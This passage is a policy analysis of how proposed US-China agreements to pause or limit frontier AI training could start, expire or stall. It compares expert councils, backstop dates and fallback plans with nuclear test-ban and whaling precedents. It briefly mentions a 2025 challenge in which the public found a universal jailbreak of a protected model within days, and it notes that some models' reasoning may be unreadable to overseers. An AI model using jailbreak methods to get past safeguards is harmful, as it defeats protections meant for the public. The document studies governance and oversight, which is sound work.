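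Plan A expects the deal to fall apart eventually, so it cannot wait forever for better evidence. Alexander gives two other reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous training would eventually need only university-scale hardware. Second, inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project could use to reach superintelligence after somewhat more than ten years. Scher and colleagues would slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, which is partly why they can consider a halt lasting decades. If those restrictions failed, they would face much the same deadline.

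### Could experts decide?

All of these proposals except the fixed date need somebody to judge whether AI has become safe enough, and most would leave that judgment to scientists. The result would depend heavily on the question governments asked them. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and the other 62 percent gave it less. If a treaty had let a simple majority of researchers lift the limits once they put the risk below 10 percent, they could have done so in 2023. If it had required nine out of ten to agree, 62 percent would have been far too few.

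Finke considers asking an expert council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The limits would end once lifting them would no longer substantially increase that risk. (The paper as printed states this condition backwards, which would end the agreement when it was doing the most good.) If the council estimated the risk at 3 percent with the limits and 5 percent without them, one government might call the difference small, while another could reply that 2 percent of eight billion people is 160 million. The experts could not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

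A narrower question would leave less to argue about. Finke suggests a list of problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, perhaps including a proof that an AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. But even exact questions can take a long time to settle. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Computers can now check many proofs quickly, but someone still has to judge whether the mathematical definition of harm covers the harms that matter.

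Practical tests are easier to set but may make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give dangerous answers. None found a method that worked on every question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A council that met between the two tests might have approved the system.

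Governments would also fight over the appointments. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and may own shares that would rise in value if the limits ended. Excluding these people would remove much of the bias, but also much of the knowledge. Experts may also keep limits in place too long, because one who wrongly approves a dangerous system could share the blame for a disaster, while few people would notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay.

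Nate Soares of MIRI expects the error to favor approval. In comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that people who work with AI on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares thinks the honest finding may be that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence at all, which a council set up to decide *when* to resume might find hard to say.

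Whaling shows that politicians can also overrule experts by keeping a limit in place. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to reconsider by 1990, after scientists had assessed the stocks. Its scientific committee developed a cautious method for setting catch limits and unanimously recommended it. The commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, and the committee's chairman resigned. In 1994, the commission accepted the method but kept the ban pending an agreement on inspections, which members never reached. By then, many governments opposed whaling however plentiful the whales were. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

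An AI council could have an American and a Chinese section, each choosing half of its members from the other country's nominees. Easing a limit would require a majority in both sections. Approval would be slow, but a mistaken approval could be impossible to reverse. The treaty should also set the question and the pass mark before anyone knows which companies would benefit. Finke proposes a modest first step that needs no treaty: surveying experts in both countries about which risks they fear and which solutions they find promising.

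### Preparing for expiry

A fixed end date avoids most of these arguments, but it also lets everyone prepare for that date. Under a cap on training, companies could still buy chips to serve customers, build power plants, collect data and test new methods in small runs. When the cap expired, they could use all of this for training. The chips and methods accumulated under the cap could make AI development more dangerous after the agreement than before it. Finke adds that the date would be a natural focus for companies' lobbying against renewal.

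In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson estimates how much faster a race could go after a pause. He starts from the AI Futures Project's assumption that ten times as much compute would make a runaway burst of AI research about five times as fast. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day. Companies could also start using published algorithms that regulators had banned.

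The same rule gives a rough idea of what could happen after Finke's five years. If compute grew at the slower rate that Plan A assumes for the later 2030s, it would be ten times as large at expiry, and the burst would be five times as fast. At the rate Plan A assumes for the early 2030s, the burst would be about 280 times as fast.

Davidson doubts that governments would go through with Plan A's remedy of destroying the new data centers. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return, and the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

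Davidson leans toward limiting chips instead and letting software improve slowly. If that proved wrong, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they had already built. However, better software could leak to secret projects, and it might produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson thinks getting more capability from larger models is probably safer in that respect, and he is not sure which approach is better overall.

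Finke's gradual increases would also weaken the incentive to stockpile chips, because a company could not use its whole stockpile for one training run on the first day. Suppose the cap started at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and tripled every six months. It would pass 10<sup>27</sup>, roughly the estimated training compute for Claude Mythos, at the seventh increase, three years after the first. Inspectors would have to stay throughout, so the treaty would need to keep monitoring in force after the original cap expired.

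Governments would also have to decide when to vote on renewal. The 1991 START treaty required the two sides to meet at least a year before it expired. An early decision against renewal would give AI companies a year to prepare openly, while a late one would keep them uncertain but leave regulators little time to write new rules. If the limits rose gradually, the parties could decide early with less risk, because a company that knew the date would still have to wait for each increase.

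## What happens if the trigger never fires

Any of these triggers could fail to fire. A deadline can pass without an agreement, as the one for AI red lines is about to, and inspectors may never pass their tests because one government withholds access. The default then determines which rules apply, possibly for decades. A government that is happy with the default has little reason to help the trigger fire.

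### Who gains from each default

| If the trigger never fires | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current phase continues | Whoever likes the present rules best. During talks, this is usually the country in the lead. During a halt, it is anyone who wants no more AI progress | The US-China dialogue; the halt in the MIRI treaty |
| The agreement lapses | Countries and companies that are ready to race | The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026 |
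| The next phase starts on a backstop date | Supporters of the next phase | The European Commission's proposal for high-risk AI rules |
| The parties must meet and decide | Any government that has a veto and can live with the rules that apply in the meantime | Finke's plan after its first five years |
| A state turns to a plan of its own | The state with the most chips and the best intelligence services | Plans B and C of the AI Futures Project |

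New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. The treaty had no provision for extending the limits past February 2026, so they expired without either government having to violate it.

The default affects bargaining long before anyone tests the trigger. Suppose two governments agree that limits on training will start once inspectors pass a test, but disagree about the pass mark. If the default is more talks, a government that dislikes limits will ask for a very high mark, because it gets what it wants when the inspectors fail. If the limits start in 2030 whether or not the inspectors pass, the same government has to worry about obeying limits that its rival could secretly break, so it might help pay for the inspectors' equipment. Only a government that expects to keep its word has this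 incentive, since one that planned to cheat would welcome limits that nobody could check.

How much a country will give up for a deal also depends on what it expects to happen without one. In an online exchange about Plan A, the AI Futures Project argued that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The critic it was answering, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China sees itself as falling behind. China is behind in AI models but leads in batteries, robots, power plants and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of eight months could be fatal. The threat to throttle China's progress, which Salib and Goldstein recommend, is meant to change that view by making China's prospects without a deal worse.

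### What the proposals fall back on

Roadmaps that begin with talks mostly let AI development continue if later phases never come, while those that begin with a ban mostly keep the ban. Belfield's domestic rules, the Venice statement and the White House Accord are in the first group. So is Anthropic's offer to pause if others do, because everyone keeps working until the condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's statement is in the second group, since its ban stays until scientists and the public approve. *A Narrow Path* plans for 20 years of safety measures but does not say what happens if the world is still not ready.

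The MIRI treaty moves from one group to the other at stage four, when its halt begins. Leaving the treaty would not free a country from that halt. Scher and colleagues would subject a state that has withdrawn to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. These could include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centers, though only as a last resort. The same article covers countries that never joined, and members promise not to retaliate.

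Scher and colleagues say they stated this explicitly because the treaty depends on deterrence. But governments will be much more reluctant to join a treaty they may never be able to leave. It is also doubtful that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centers over a disputed training run. The threat is more believable against smaller countries, so the default is stricter for them than for the two powers that would lead the treaty.

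Under Plan A's defaults, the pause continues if nobody solves alignment, and the two countries destroy the newer data centers if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project devotes a supplement, *Deal Decline*, to the danger of collapse. *Introducing Plan A* cites as precedents the START treaties, which lasted a few decades before the war in Ukraine undermined them, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. These are only two cases, and the Montreal Protocol has lasted much longer, but they explain why the AI Futures Project doesn't count on a 50-year pause.

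The plan has no default for an ordinary disagreement, according to the same online critique. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The president and Xi bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic asks what the governments should do between yelling and destroying each other's data centers. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better procedure, and thinks even this loose arrangement is a significant improvement on the status quo.

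That may be true, but the scenario doesn't say whether the Chinese company may continue its work while the leaders argue. A long argument benefits China if the work continues and the United States if it must stop. A 60-day standstill would at least settle this in advance. The MIRI treaty is more definite, giving an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A council led by the United States and China then judges the complaint, so a dispute between those two could end in the same deadlock.

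The threat to destroy data centers is also harder to manage than the threat of nuclear retaliation. As the critic notes, radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous training run had begun. A country whose economy depended less on chips might gain from the destruction. Friedman points out that data centers left deliberately vulnerable could give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis or to act on a false alarm.

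If global coordination fails, Amodei's plan leaves its first two steps in place. Evaluators would stay inside the companies, and democratic countries would keep their common standards and their limits on the rate of progress. But Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, so these limits could slow development only as far as the American lead allowed. Unless Chinese companies slowed down too, the delay would be much shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

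### Plans for a race

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take. Mowshowitz summarizes them:

- Plan S shuts down the development of more powerful AI. The AI Futures Project sympathizes with it but thinks that such an agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for.
- Plan B fights China, using sabotage to hold back rival projects and gain time.
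- Plan C "burns the lead", which means that the leading developers spend whatever advantage they have on safety work before they go further.
- Plan D races to superintelligence.

According to Lifland, the group wants the United States to pause early and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while hindering China to gain time, as in Plan B.

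The switch to Plan B also depends on a trigger, which is vague because an American president would have to judge China's determination with no set date for giving up on the talks. The pause would also weaken Plan B. In Gan's scenario, a rival six months behind catches up after a year, so if the talks lasted that long, the United States might no longer have a lead that would let it go slowly. China could keep negotiating just to erase that lead. Without an early pause, China might not take the talks seriously, but the pause needs a deadline, perhaps six months away, for the president to decide whether the talks are making progress.

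Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, worries that some campaigners have no fallback. He uses "SURA" for the view that people, companies and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. He too would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to agree to pause among themselves, for a period equal to their joint lead over the nearest company that does not. They would use nearly superintelligent AI to do alignment research, then release a system just before the others overtook them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause.

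His plan needs careful companies to be ahead when the moment comes. If they stop early and alone, they lose their lead, and he doubts that this would bring a global pause much closer. The AI Futures Project does have a plan for a continuing race, so his criticism does not apply to it. But its early pause would use up some of the same lead, and people who agree about the danger could reasonably disagree about when to use it.

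Preparing for a race can also make a deal less likely. A longer American lead makes Plan C safer for the United States, so Washington needs an agreement less. If China discovered preparations to sabotage its laboratories, it would have good reason to think the talks were a cover. But some preparations, such as better security against theft, both protect a lead in a race and make an agreement harder to cheat on.

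Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. A failure to solve alignment would then trigger a stricter phase, but only if leaders recognized the failure, which Soares thinks they are unlikely to do.

### Thirty years of waiting for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but its trigger for taking effect has not been met in 30 years. The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power plants or research reactors at the time. The drafters chose these states so that the treaty would bind every country able to build a bomb. India, which had already refused to sign, objected to a rule that made the treaty depend on India's ratification.

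Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a notice from CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the treaty. But Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brings the treaty no closer to taking effect.

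The treaty's default was that if it was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference on how to speed up ratification. These conferences have taken place about every two years since 1999. They can urge the holdouts to ratify, but they can't change the list or bring the treaty into force without them.

Even so, much of the next phase began without the trigger. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996, and it has built about 300 of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested, about ten times in all, compared with more than 2,000 tests before. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026),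 written for an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes the treaty as functioning and all its signatories as complying.

The treaty only partly explains why testing stopped. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. These countries had the results of hundreds of earlier tests and could increasingly rely on computer simulations. The treaty probably mattered more for France and China. Both announced that they needed a few last tests, rushed through them in 1995 and 1996, and then stopped.

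The treaty's supporters also lack an important tool, the on-site inspection, which no one can demand until the treaty takes effect. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny. Distant instruments can miss a very small explosion, so a site visit might have settled the matter. Funding problems also threatened the monitoring work in August 2026, when the European Union again called for ratifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

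Governments can build and run a verification system while they wait, which is encouraging for AI. The restraint would be harder to copy, because an AI company learns a great deal from its next training run, while the main nuclear powers had little left to learn from another explosion. The monitoring stations also stayed useful over the years, but AI inspectors would have to keep adapting to smaller training sites.

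### Combining conditions

The 44-state rule shows how a trigger with too many conditions can fail. If each state had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.98<sup>44</sup>, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 10 percent. The Montreal Protocol required only 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, and it took effect on the planned day. An AI treaty could require ratification only by the few countries that make advanced chips or train frontier models and let the rest join later, although the United States and China would still each have a veto.

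AI roadmaps are more likely to combine different kinds of condition. Suppose that limits on training depend on two independent events. Inspectors have a 50 percent chance of passing an agreed test within five years, and an AI system has a 40 percent chance of crossing a capability threshold in the same period. There are four possible outcomes.

| After five years | Chance | If both are required | If either is enough |
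|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have passed and AI has crossed the threshold | 20% | Limits start | Limits start |
| Only the inspectors have passed | 30% | No limits | Limits start |
| Only the AI threshold has been crossed | 20% | No limits | Limits start |
| Neither has happened | 30% | No limits | No limits |

The limits have a 20 percent chance of starting if the treaty requires both events, and a 70 percent chance if either is enough. Requiring both helps a government that opposes limits, because it can prevent them by blocking one event. Stalling is harder if either is enough, but the limits could then start before anyone can check compliance, or while AI is still well short of the danger they are meant to address.

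The events may not be independent. A frightening new model might persuade governments to fund inspectors, making the two events more likely to happen together. At the extreme, the chance of both would rise to 40 percent and the chance of at least one would fall to 50 percent. Fast progress could instead make inspection harder by shrinking the computers that dangerous training needs. If the two events never happened together, a treaty's limits would never start if it required both, and would have a 90 percent chance of starting if it accepted either.

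### Adding a backstop date

Now suppose the treaty has a backstop that starts the limits after five years even if the trigger has not fired. The limits are then certain to start if the governments keep their word. But if the treaty requires both events, there is an 80 percent chance that the date starts the limits. In half of all cases, they start before the inspectors have passed their test, and each government would have to trust its rival or break the agreement. The backstop mainly prevents endless delay, but it creates a substantial risk that the limits start badly.

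Drafters sometimes include an unpleasant default to push the parties to agree before it takes effect, but this can fail. In 2011, the US Congress gave a bipartisan committee a few months to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings. If it failed, automatic cuts would fall on both military and domestic programs, so each party would lose something it cared about. The committee did not reach a deal, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began in March 2013. Two rival states would find it even harder to compromise, and could more easily refuse to carry out the default.

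A date five years away could also come far too late, since Gan's whole timeline takes only 18 months. The backstop could instead be timed from the first event. For example, once an AI system crossed the threshold, inspectors would have six months to get ready, and the limits would then start whether or not they were ready. With the same invented chances, and allowing for the extra six months, the limits would start about 40 percent of the time. Governments would never impose the limits on harmless AI, and neither government could delay them for long by obstructing the inspectors. The governments would still have to agree that the threshold had been crossed, which is the harder problem.

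The safest backstop would start only the limits that the parties could verify by the backstop date. If inspectors had not passed the full test, governments could begin with a cap on new gigawatt-scale data centers, which satellites can monitor, and add limits on training after the inspectors passed. A government that opposed limits would still gain something from stalling, but less than if no limits took effect. A cap alone would also be easier to tolerate if the date turned out to be wrong.

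### When the first phase becomes permanent

Critics of gradual roadmaps suspect that early phases replace limits. Leaders can announce a dialogue or a hotline, receive credit for acting, and face less pressure to do anything harder. The partial test ban of 1963 is good evidence for this. Much of the public anger about testing had been over radioactive fallout, and it faded after the treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which largely stopped the fallout from them. Governments took another 33 years to finish a complete ban, and they kept developing new weapons in the meantime.

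Defenders can point to the same treaty. The 1963 ban spared people a great deal of radiation, and negotiators had already failed to get a complete ban, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty. Later negotiators could also build on it. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, makes a similar case for AI in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even without the rest of the plan, and that a poor version could grow into a better one. Sheehan's case for dialogue likewise does not depend on a binding agreement.

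Both sides are partly right, because early phases differ in what they leave behind. The test ban's preparatory commission left a working monitoring network. A chip registry or a series of trial inspections would likewise make later limits quicker to introduce. The US-China incident channel is worth setting up because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not help either country find a hidden training run. The White House Accord might produce useful audits, but the results go to company boards, and Beijing would learn very little from them.

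The larger problem with a permanent first phase for AI is that companies can keep training more powerful models while it lasts. Individual nuclear explosions did not become more dangerous because talks about testing lasted thirty years. If AI talks went on for even three years without producing limits, inspectors would face better algorithms and many more chips, and companies with more money at stake would probably lobby harder against restrictions. Governments that start talks should therefore publish each year how many chips they have registered and how many trial inspections they have completed, so that outsiders can tell whether the talks are preparing for limits or replacing them.
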